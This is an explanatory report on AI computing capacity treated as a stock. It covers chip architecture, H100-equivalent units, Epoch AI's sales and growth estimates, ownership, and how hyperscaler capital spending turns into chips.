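# AI Computing Capacity as a Stock: Investment, Shortages, Export Controls and Algorithmic Efficiency

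## AI chips, computing power and how a stock of them grows

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Developers use them to train AI models and then to run the models for users. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. The world's AI chips form a stock of computing capacity that grows through purchases and shrinks as chips are retired. Factory capacity, electricity supplies and export rules limit how much anyone can add and where. Better algorithms let the same chips do more work.

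Companies count the stock because it limits how many models they can train and how many users they can serve. Chips and computing time also make up 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Governments count the stock because they treat chips as strategic technology. The United States restricts their export to China, and several governments place legal obligations on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing to train. Chips are also easier to count than most inputs to AI, such as talent or ideas, because they are physical objects and a handful of firms design nearly all of them. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025.

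### What the chip does

A neural network consists largely of parameters, often billions of them, which are numbers adjusted during training. To process an input, the chip multiplies the input's numbers by the parameters and adds up the products, layer after layer. This operation is called matrix multiplication. For example, multiplying 8 rows of 128 input numbers by a 128 by 128 grid of parameters produces 8 × 128 entries. Each entry takes 128 multiplications and about as many additions, so this one small step takes roughly 262,000 operations. No entry depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute them all at once.

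A second convenient property of matrix multiplication is that the arithmetic grows faster than the data, as *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, points out. Doubling the sides of two square matrices gives the chip four times as many numbers to fetch but eight times as many operations to perform. Large matrices therefore suit a chip that can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory.

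An ordinary processor (CPU) handles AI calculations inefficiently because it loads values from memory, calculates, stores the result and starts again, so the arithmetic has to wait for the memory. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes two alternatives. A GPU packs thousands of arithmetic units into one processor, which gives it around ten times a CPU's throughput on a typical training job, but each unit still fetches its inputs from small stores on the chip and writes its intermediate results back. A TPU connects its units in a grid, called a "systolic array", of 128 by 128 or, in recent versions, 256 by 256. The chip first loads parameters into the grid and then streams the input data through. Each unit multiplies, adds the product to the running sum from its neighbour, and passes the new sum on. Nothing goes back to memory until the finished sum leaves the grid. This design makes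 a TPU less flexible, and it cannot run a word processor, for example. *AI Chips*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, defines all AI chips by this trade-off, in which they gain speed on AI calculations at the expense of other calculations.

Google is describing its own product here, and the contrast between TPUs and GPUs has narrowed. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, also has matrix units, called Tensor Cores. Nvidia lists the H100 at 67 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit arithmetic on the Tensor Cores. The higher figure relies on a shortcut that skips some of the zeros; without it, the figure is 1,979 trillion. Part of the remaining gap comes from the shorter numbers. Wiring is now perhaps the clearer difference. Each TPU links directly to its four or six nearest neighbours, which is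 cheap and scales to thousands of chips, whereas GPUs sit in smaller groups in which any chip can reach any other quickly.

### Work done and the speed of doing it

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition, and the size of a computing job is the total number of FLOP it requires. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second, written FLOP/s. Writers on AI often confuse the two units, partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either.

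Suppose a training job needs 10^25 FLOP and runs on 10,000 H100s, each of which can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose also that utilisation, the share of peak capacity that does useful work, is 40 per cent. The cluster then delivers about 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s and finishes in a little under 15 days. With 20,000 chips at the same utilisation, the same 10^25 FLOP would take about a week.

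Training means producing a model by adjusting its parameters. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Many chips can do both, but the two jobs strain them differently. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* notes that inference adds a new concern, latency, which is the time a user waits. The textbook chapter on TPUs gives the example of a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, spread over 32 TPU v4 chips. Each chip holds 12.5 billion bytes of the model and can read about 1.2 trillion bytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor, so one full read takes about 10 milliseconds. Producing each successive piece of text requires such a read, so the model cannot generate text for a user faster than about one piece per 10 milliseconds, no matter how fast the chips do arithmetic.

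An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, or about 590 operations per byte. When a workload performs fewer operations per byte than that, the chip's arithmetic units are idle part of the time. Operators usually address this by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter it reads for all of them.

### A common unit

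Different chips can be added together by converting them to a common unit, here the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip deliveries, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. One Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. One Amazon Trainium2, which peaks at 1,299 trillion operations per second, counts as about 0.66.

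Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a base figure of 1,979 trillion, half the 3,958 trillion in Nvidia's specifications. The higher figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a matrix. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, the figure for ordinary "dense" work is half as large. Dividing one maker's dense figure by another's sparse one therefore gives a ratio that is wrong by a factor of two.

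Computing power is measured in 8-bit operations because Epoch AI believes the major laboratories now use 8-bit numbers widely, for training as well as inference. The choice usually matters little, because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the operations per second. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8, so operations multiplied by bits are about the same in both cases.

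The main weakness of H100e is that it relies on paper specifications and ignores memory and networks. Two chips with equal H100e can generate text at quite different speeds, as the 10-millisecond case suggests. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, listed on its *AI chips* page, that accounts for memory and communication between chips. H100e remains the better-established measure for adding up general capacity, but it is a rougher measure of the capacity to serve users.

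### Stock, flow and what use does to them

A stock is an amount at a point in time, and a flow is an amount over a period. The UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules* requires the flows recorded in national accounts to capture every change between one stock figure and the next. Statisticians usually estimate a stock of machinery using the method in the OECD manual *Measuring Capital* (2009). They add up past investment, then correct for retirement and for the efficiency that ageing assets lose.

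Applied to AI chips, the identity is:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + (spending on chips × capacity per dollar)

In symbols, with a cap on additions:

K(t+1) = K(t) − R(t) + min[ I(t) × p(t), M(t), P(t) ]

K is the stock in H100e, R is the capacity that owners retire during the year, I is the money they spend on chips, and p is the capacity that a dollar buys. At the H100's 2022 price of about $34,000, a billion dollars bought roughly 29,000 H100e. M is the most capacity that factories can make in the year, and P is the most that new buildings and electricity supply can support. A million H100s draw up to 0.7 gigawatts, and a data centre typically needs about twice the power its chips draw, so P can be a serious limit. P first limits operational capacity, which counts only chips running in data centres. Sold capacity can exceed operational capacity because buyers can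 leave delivered chips in a warehouse.

The identity has no term for use because computing does not consume chips. Burning a barrel of oil removes it from the stock of oil, but after a training run occupies 10,000 chips for three months, the same 10,000 chips are available again. The run uses up only the chips' time. A thousand chips supply 24,000 chip-hours a day, and if jobs fill only 15,000 of those hours, the other 9,000 cannot be saved for a busier day.

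Economists call this flow capital services. The OECD's *Productivity and economic growth* gives the example of a taxi, whose services are its trips and the distance it drives, not the price the car would sell for. Deciding how to use AI chips therefore means dividing a flow, and an hour spent on training leaves an hour less for inference. Companies also share this flow. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing capacity from cloud companies, so a table of chip users will look quite different from a table of chip owners, and adding the two together would count the same chips twice.

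Only failure, retirement and obsolescence shrink the stock, and obsolescence does so indirectly. The OECD gives a ten-year-old lorry less weight than a new one when it adds up a fleet's productive capacity. In a count of H100e, however, an old chip keeps its full rated speed for as long as it works. A faster chip lowers the old one's market value at once, but it reduces computing capacity only when an owner removes the old chip because a new one would make better use of the electricity and floor space.

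### Effective compute and doubling times

Hardware is half of the account. If a new training method reaches the same result with a quarter of the arithmetic, every chip in the world can do four times as much of that kind of work. Effective compute expresses this as a product:

E = A × K

K is physical compute, and A is the efficiency of algorithms relative to a base year, when A equals 1. If A is 4, a result that took 10^25 FLOP in the base year takes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* relies on such gains to argue that smaller, cheaper models will soon match today's best, so a chip shortage need not leave ordinary users with worse AI.

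A and K grow in different ways. A better chip helps only those who buy it, whereas a better algorithm can in principle run on the whole existing stock, including old chips, once people adopt it. A is also much harder to measure. We can count chips, but the saving from an algorithm depends on the task and the method of comparison, so treating A as a single number is a simplification.

Writers give growth sometimes as a factor per year and sometimes as a doubling time. For a yearly growth factor g, the conversion is:

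doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

For g = 2.5, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916, or about nine months. It is about 20 months for g = 1.5, six months for g = 4 and under four months for g = 10. To convert a doubling time in months back to an annual growth factor, use g = 2^(12 ÷ months). Growth of 2.5 times a year is an increase of 150 per cent, and over three years it compounds to almost 16 times.

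Because E is the product of A and K, their growth factors multiply. If A and K each double in a year, E quadruples, which means it doubles every six months.

### Three years by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. The stock begins at 1 million H100e, and each year owners retire a tenth of the stock they held at the start of the year. Factories can make at most 2.4 million H100e a year, and electricity is plentiful. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every year.

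| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock (million H100e) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Planned spending ($ billion) | 55 | 88 | 120 |
| H100e per $ billion, before any shortage | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Capacity the money would buy (million) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Capacity added (million) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Capacity retired (million) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Closing stock, K (million) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
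| Algorithmic efficiency, A, at year's end | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Effective compute, E = A × K (million) | 4 | 16 | 48 |

In the third year, buyers have enough money for 3.6 million H100e, but factories can make only 2.4 million. Buyers either leave $40 billion unspent or bid up prices until the full $120 billion buys only 2.4 million. In the second case, a billion dollars buys 20,000 H100e instead of 30,000, and spending is a poor guide to capacity because part of the money has gone into higher prices.

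The flow of new chips rises by only 9 per cent that year, from 2.2 to 2.4 million, yet the stock grows by half. This is because even a flat flow of new chips would be large relative to the existing stock. A headline about "growth in AI compute" can refer to either rate.

Retirements have a fairly small effect on the total. Epoch AI's sales database does not subtract them, on the grounds that recent chips make up most of a fast-growing stock. Leaving them out of the table would give a closing stock of 6.7 million instead of 6.0 million, about 12 per cent too high. The error would be larger if growth slowed or if chips wore out sooner.

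## How much AI computing capacity exists and how fast it has grown

By the end of 2025, the main chip designers had sold AI chips with the computing capacity of about 20 million Nvidia H100s (20 million H100e), and well over half of that capacity was less than a year old. The total is an estimate from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its sales database. Most designers do not publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works from what each one does disclose: revenue for Nvidia, a supplier's revenue for Google and one line in an earnings release for Amazon. The evidence is much better for some designers than for others.

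### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue between chip models, mostly on the strength of what executives say on earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated average price:

chips sold = compute revenue × the model's share of revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. If 3 per cent of this came from software and cloud services, and the H100 and its close relative the H200 brought in 80 per cent of the rest, Nvidia sold about 2.8 million of these chips at Epoch AI's central price for 2024 of about $28,200. The price is the least certain input. Epoch AI's range of $25,000 to $32,000 gives 3.2 million chips at the low price and 2.5 million at the high one.

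Since revenue shares are uncertain too, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each input at random from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90 per cent range. For a single chip model in a single quarter, most of these ranges extend to a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median.

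In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimate. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwells through October, excluding China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so he was describing 3 million packages. Epoch AI's model has 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Blackwell gap matters more because each package counts as about 2.5 H100e. Huang's numbers convert to 11.6 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million, so Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia may be 7 or 8 per cent too low.

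For Google the calculation runs through Broadcom, the company that turns Google's TPU designs into physical chips and orders their manufacture. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Custom accelerators made up around 65 per cent of it, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to Google. The price per chip comes from a production-cost model, which adds up the processor die, the HBM, the advanced packaging that joins them and the surrounding parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

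price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The latest TPU in the model, the v7, costs Broadcom roughly $5,000 to make. At a 50 per cent margin it would sell for $10,000, and at 65 per cent for about $14,300. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price is $12,000, and outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

Epoch AI also has to guess which TPU versions Google bought, and this guess affects its estimate of the number of chips far more than its estimate of their total capacity. At Epoch AI's prices, $12 billion would buy either 2.9 million v6e chips, with a capacity of 2.7 million H100e, or 1 million v7 chips, with a capacity of 2.3 million H100e.

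Estimates based on indirect evidence can be far off. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, largely from satellite images of two big data centres that Amazon runs for Anthropic. It estimated that the two sites held about a million chips, then scaled up to include Trainium2s elsewhere. In February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", which could mean either delivered or already working. Epoch AI now uses that figure, which lowered its estimate by about 0.7 million H100e, under 4 per cent of the world total.

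Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei combines counts by outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 units of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein projected 350,000. The US Commerce Department's figure for all Ascend chips was 200,000, perhaps counting only those made entirely in China. Epoch AI settled on about 600,000 910Cs plus 200,000 of the older 910B, and its simulation gives a range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Bernstein's numbers would come to about 390,000 H100e, well below that range. The simulation reflects only the inputs Epoch AI chose, and most of the uncertainty is about which analyst to believe.

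The remaining chipmakers add little capacity. The estimate for AMD relies on its disclosure that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Cambricon, a Chinese designer, publishes its unit sales, and the roughly 110,000 AI chips it sold in 2025 add only about 29,000 H100e. Epoch AI leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, Intel's, and those of start-ups such as Cerebras, and thinks that together they probably make up less than a tenth of world capacity.

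### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI published its first total, more than 15 million H100e, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* on 8 January 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) added that such a stock would need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. The figure of 20 million came only weeks later, but the increase mostly reflects another quarter of sales data, because Nvidia's accounts had previously run only to late October.

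Epoch AI also published the quarterly estimates behind these totals. The table below sums them through September 2025, with the Trainium2 estimates scaled down to match Amazon's count. The fourth-quarter figures come from Voronoi's chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same unit.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold during the year (million H100e) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 13.7 |
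| Total sold since January 2022 (million H100e) | 0.3 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 20.5 |
| Growth in yearly sales | – | 4.6 times | 4.0 times | 2.7 times |
| Growth in the total | – | 5.6 times | 4.3 times | 3.0 times |

The series overstates early growth because it starts from zero in 2022, leaving out AI chips that already existed. It also covers only Nvidia and Google until 2024, when AMD, Amazon and Huawei are added, so part of the fourfold rise that year comes from wider coverage. Sales by Nvidia and Google alone rose about 3.1 times in 2024.

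All of this capacity has been sold, but a delivered chip still needs a server, a network, cooling and a power connection before it can do any work. Alderson says in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* that a finished chip takes a month or more to come online after leaving TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, even in ideal conditions. He adds that the liquid cooling in Nvidia's GB200 systems has caused significant delays. This matters for the 2025 total because Blackwell chips, most of them in systems of this kind, supplied most of Nvidia's new capacity that year.

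In a fast-growing stock, even a short delay leaves a lot of capacity idle. If every chip takes L months to install and the stock grows by a factor g each year, then:

operational capacity ≈ sold capacity × g^(−L ÷ 12)

The total tripled in 2025, so if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of the 20.5 million H100e were running at the end of the year. If they take six months, about 12 million were. Adding up the quarterly sales gives almost the same results. There is little evidence for choosing between the two delays, so 12 to 16 million is a fair range for operational capacity at the end of 2025.

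A constant delay between sale and operation reduces operational capacity but not its growth rate. If the delay were getting longer, say because data centres were waiting for electricity, operational capacity would grow more slowly than sales.

### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI computing capacity, and they can look contradictory.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | What it measures | Whose chips | Period |
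|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 10 months | The stock | Nvidia | From 2019 |
| 3.3 times | 7 months | Quarterly additions | All tracked makers | From 2022 |
| About 6 times | Under 5 months | Quarterly additions | All tracked makers | 2023 |
| About 2.5 times | 9 months | Quarterly additions | All tracked makers | From 2024 |

The figure of 3.3 (90 per cent range 2.7 to 4.1) comes from a trend fitted to the capacity sold in each quarter, so it measures growth in sales rather than the stock, although Epoch AI introduces it as growth in "total available computing capacity". The last two rows come from Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which applies later data to the same kind of quantity and splits the period in two.

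The three lower rows are consistent once growth is split into these two periods. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 times a year multiplies quarterly sales by 37.5, about the same as three years at a steady 3.35. An average of 3.3 is therefore reasonable for the whole period, but it blends a one-off surge with the slower growth that followed. Epoch AI links the surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to the arrival of the H100. The 2.5 rate seems the better guide to future growth. Over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year compounds to 36-fold, compared with about 16-fold at 2.5.

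The 2.3 figure differs in more ways because it covers one company over a period that includes several years before the boom. It also measures growth in the stock, which includes old chips and so responds to a surge in sales with some delay. If additions keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. While growth in additions is slowing, the stock can grow faster than additions, as it did in 2025, when the stock tripled and additions were 2.7 times those of 2024.

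Steady growth of 2.5 times a year also means that 60 per cent of the stock is always less than a year old (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5) and 84 per cent is less than two years old, which is why Epoch AI ignores retirements.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs Epoch AI finds of this are not statistically significant. It suggests that buyers may just have been between chip generations. Nvidia had recognised no revenue from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

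Makers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales then kept growing 2.5-fold a year, makers sold another 22 million or so by the end of September 2026, bringing the overall total to about 42 million. That total would be about 40 million if sales grew 2-fold a year and about 45 million if they grew 3-fold. At the 2.5-fold rate, it would pass 50 million before the end of December. The error could be larger than this range suggests, because these figures are extrapolated from a 2025 base that is itself an estimate.

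### Who makes the chips and who owns them

In the fourth quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied 2.96 million H100 equivalents, or 65.5 per cent of the capacity that the five largest designers sold, according to Voronoi. Google's TPUs came second with 976,000. AMD and Amazon each sold a little over 220,000, and Huawei sold 132,000.

Ownership is also concentrated, but among different companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of world capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Applying those shares to the sales totals, their holdings rose from about 1.6 million H100e to more than 14 million, roughly ninefold in under two years. All other owners' combined holdings grew about sixfold over the same period.

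Google owns the most AI computing capacity. By the end of 2025, its TPUs alone amounted to almost 3.8 million H100e, about 18 per cent of all capacity sold, not counting the Nvidia chips it has bought. Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use all of this capacity because Google rents out a large part of it or assigns it to other products, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* points out. OpenAI mostly rents its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100e, based on the electric power the company disclosed for its data centres.

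Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, reaching 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, and the average chip became about a fifth more powerful (1.65 × 1.21 ≈ 2). By this arithmetic, most of the increase came from shipping more chips, although Epoch AI emphasises the shift to more powerful ones.

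A doubling in one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. TPU shipments seem to have been flat for half a year before jumping, since the second-quarter figure of about 1 million H100e was barely above the 976,000 of late 2025. They roughly doubled from late 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, which is close to the pace of the overall market. TPU sales are also becoming a less reliable measure of how many of the chips Google owns, because Google and Broadcom have begun selling them directly to outside customers, including Anthropic.

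### What the unit leaves out

Every total so far is based on peak 8-bit operations per second, but Google's purchases suggest that buyers consider more than this. The TPU v6e counts as 0.93 H100e and costs Google about $4,100. The older v5p counts as 0.46 H100e and costs about $6,000, nearly three times as much per H100e. Even so, Epoch AI believes Google kept buying v5ps after the v6e arrived, probably because the v5p has much more memory and suits some training jobs better.

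Nvidia also sells chips that differ in memory but count the same. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, yet each counts as 1 H100e. The B300, a Blackwell chip, has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200 and sells for perhaps $6,000 more, but both count as 2.5. Customers who upgrade within either pair pay for a real improvement that does not appear in the total.

Suppose, for example, that a company serves a model whose parameters take up 480 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves 160 for working records of users' conversations. Without these records, the chips would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 648, so they can hold about four times as many conversations at once, although both groups count as 8 H100e. Each time the H200s read the parameters from memory, they can use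 them for more conversations, so they should produce considerably more text per second in total, though probably less than four times as much.

AI agents typically have long records because they work through a task in many steps and keep referring back to what they have done. Communication between chips also matters because a large model has to be spread over many chips, which exchange intermediate results at every layer. A typical H100 server holds eight chips, while Nvidia's most common Blackwell system connects 72 in one rack.

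*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to capture these differences. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applies the index to the sales data and finds that capacity for agentic inference (running such agents) grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Agentic inference capacity therefore doubled about every five and a half months, and 8-bit capacity about every nine. The ratio of the two growth rates implies that the average H100e could support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

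The higher number applies to long agent sessions. Short questions put less strain on memory, so an index based on them might well grow more slowly. Training spends more of its time on large matrix multiplications, for which peak FLOP/s is a closer guide.

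## Investment: how spending becomes chips

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) between July and September 2026. That was 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Capex is spending on lasting assets, and probably less than half of it goes on AI chips. The rest pays for buildings, power equipment, networks and the servers that hold the chips, and some of it is spent years before any chip is running.

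### Where a dollar goes

Alphabet gives the clearest split. In that quarter about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and 35 per cent on data centres. The servers and networking equipment generally last six years, and the data centres seven to 40. This wide range suggests that "data centres" covers power and cooling equipment as well as buildings. In July Alphabet had split its planned spending into 60 per cent for servers and 40 per cent for data centres and networking, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The two splits do not show a trend, because the first groups networking with servers and the second groups it with data centres.

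Microsoft (2026) said on its July earnings call that roughly two-thirds of the quarter's capex went to short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. The share was about half in autumn 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Between those two quarters, total capex rose 17 per cent, from $34.9 billion to $41 billion, while the short-lived part rose by more than half, from about $17 billion to $27 billion. Higher component prices and ordinary CPUs account for some of that increase.

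Only part of the money spent on servers goes on AI chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that a complete server with eight H100s sold for about 38 per cent more than the eight chips alone. At that ratio, Alphabet's 65 cents would split into 47 cents for chips and 18 for other server parts. The true chip share is lower because cloud companies also buy networking equipment and servers without AI chips. Around 40 cents in the dollar seems a reasonable guess.

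### From order to operation

The first step is to build the data centre. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so companies have to commit money well ahead. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Meta has promised a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Texas and Louisiana, and it will start leasing the finished sites in 2028 and 2029.

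Chips come last, and the wait between order and delivery depends mostly on the queue at the factories. Installation then takes weeks to months. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, put it at about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Microsoft says that in its largest regions it cut the time from loading dock to live service by nearly half in the year to June 2026. Nvidia may record a sale before installation starts, because many of its chips go to a server maker before they reach a cloud company.

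A year's capex is therefore a poor measure of the capacity added that year. A company constructing many buildings gets few H100e per dollar at first and more once it fills them with chips. Delays also shift spending between years. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies were late delivering capacity to it.

### What a chip costs, bought or designed in-house

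The table combines price estimates from You and colleagues with each chip's rating in H100e. The Nvidia prices are midpoints of fairly wide ranges, and the Trainium2 figure is an outside analyst's estimate of Amazon's cost.

| Chip | Cost to the buyer | H100e per chip | Cost per H100e | H100e per $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2022) | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 | 26,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2024) | $28,200 | 1 | $28,200 | 35,000 |
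| Nvidia B200 (2025) | $37,200 | 2.5 | $14,900 | 67,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 | 165,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 | 192,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 | 227,000 |

Price-performance, the computing capacity a dollar buys, rose about 2.6-fold between the A100 in 2022 and the B200 in 2025, or 37 per cent a year. Epoch AI puts the historical average for AI chips at roughly 30 per cent a year. Most of the improvement comes with new generations of chips. The average price of an H100 or H200 fell only 9 per cent a year, from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025.

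The difference in rated capacity per dollar between in-house and bought chips is larger than the gain from several years of this progress. A dollar spent on Amazon's in-house Trainium2 chips buys about 2.5 times as much rated capacity as a dollar spent on Nvidia's B200s, and more than four times as much as one spent on Nvidia's H100s at their 2025 price.

Very little of this difference comes from manufacturing. A B200 costs roughly $6,400 to make, or $2,600 per H100e, and a TPU v7 costs about $5,000, or $2,200 per H100e. But Nvidia charges nearly six times its production cost, while Broadcom charges Google about 2.4 times. Amazon, which bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs, leaves its outside design partners with even thinner margins.

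The saving on a whole data centre is smaller than the saving on chips. If chips are 40 cents of each dollar spent, cutting their price by two-thirds reduces the cost of a given capacity from $1 to about 73 cents, so each dollar of capex buys 36 per cent more capacity. Google and Amazon also have to pay their own chip engineers, whose salaries are not included in the prices above. Microsoft claims a more modest gain for its own chip, the Maia 200, of 30 per cent better performance per dollar than the newest of the other hardware it runs.

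### The growth formula and the missing fifth

Capacity added in a year is spending multiplied by the capacity a dollar buys, so the growth factors multiply too:

growth in capacity added = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Hyperscaler capex grew by about 70 per cent in 2025. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, capacity added should have grown by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2. Epoch AI's sales estimates show growth by a factor of 2.7, which leaves a factor of 1.22 unexplained.

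The arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could account for all of it. The average Blackwell chip, weighting the B200 and the more expensive B300 by estimated sales, cost about $39,400 in 2025, or $15,800 per H100e. If buyers put four-fifths of their Nvidia spending into Blackwells and the rest into H100s and H200s, a million dollars bought about 59 H100e, compared with 35 in 2024. That is a 65 per cent gain in one year, and 1.7 × 1.65 gives 2.8.

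A shift in capex toward AI could also explain the gap. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, and all these companies buy equipment unrelated to AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) ties roughly three-quarters of the big five's planned 2026 spending directly to AI. If a company's capex rises from $100 billion to $170 billion in a year while its non-AI spending stays at $35 billion, its AI spending grows from $65 billion to $135 billion, a factor of 2.08. Multiplying that by 1.3 gives 2.7.

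In-house chips probably contributed less in 2025 than their low prices suggest. If Amazon received a million Trainium2s that year, it got 0.66 million H100e for $4 billion. The same money would have bought 0.27 million H100e of B200s. The difference, 0.39 million H100e, is only about 3 per cent of the 13.7 million sold worldwide. Google's spending on TPUs rose from a little over $7 billion in 2024 to about $12 billion in 2025, slightly more slowly than its total capex. This comparison is weak evidence because one of the methods used to estimate the $12 billion assumes that TPU spending grew in line with capex.

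Blackwell is the best-supported explanation, since Nvidia's statements show how quickly the new chips took over its sales. The $35 billion in the other example is invented. If both effects had been that large, capacity added would have grown 3.4 times, so at least one must have been smaller. The sales estimates are also uncertain enough that the true growth could have been nearer 2.2 or 3 times.

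### Capex in 2025, 2026 and 2027

The four largest spenders invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, though a comparison in Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* implies a slightly lower total of $360 billion to $390 billion. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024, and Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) puts the average growth of the four companies' capex in 2025 at 60 per cent. Their guidance for 2026 is about 1.8 times the $400 billion.

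| | July–September 2026 ($ billion) | Growth on a year earlier | 2026 guidance in January ($ billion) | 2026 guidance in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 30% | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 84% | over 640 | 720–740 |

Amazon's quarterly figure includes finance leases, while its guidance covers only cash spending. Alphabet and Meta would also need very large final quarters to meet their guidance, with Alphabet spending $63 billion to $73 billion and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion, so the total could well come in lower.

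Analysts have repeatedly had to raise their capex forecasts. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). Neither Amazon nor Alphabet has given a dollar figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely that year. That would be only about 37 per cent more than in 2026, so with chips improving by 30 per cent a year, the capacity added annually would grow by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.2.

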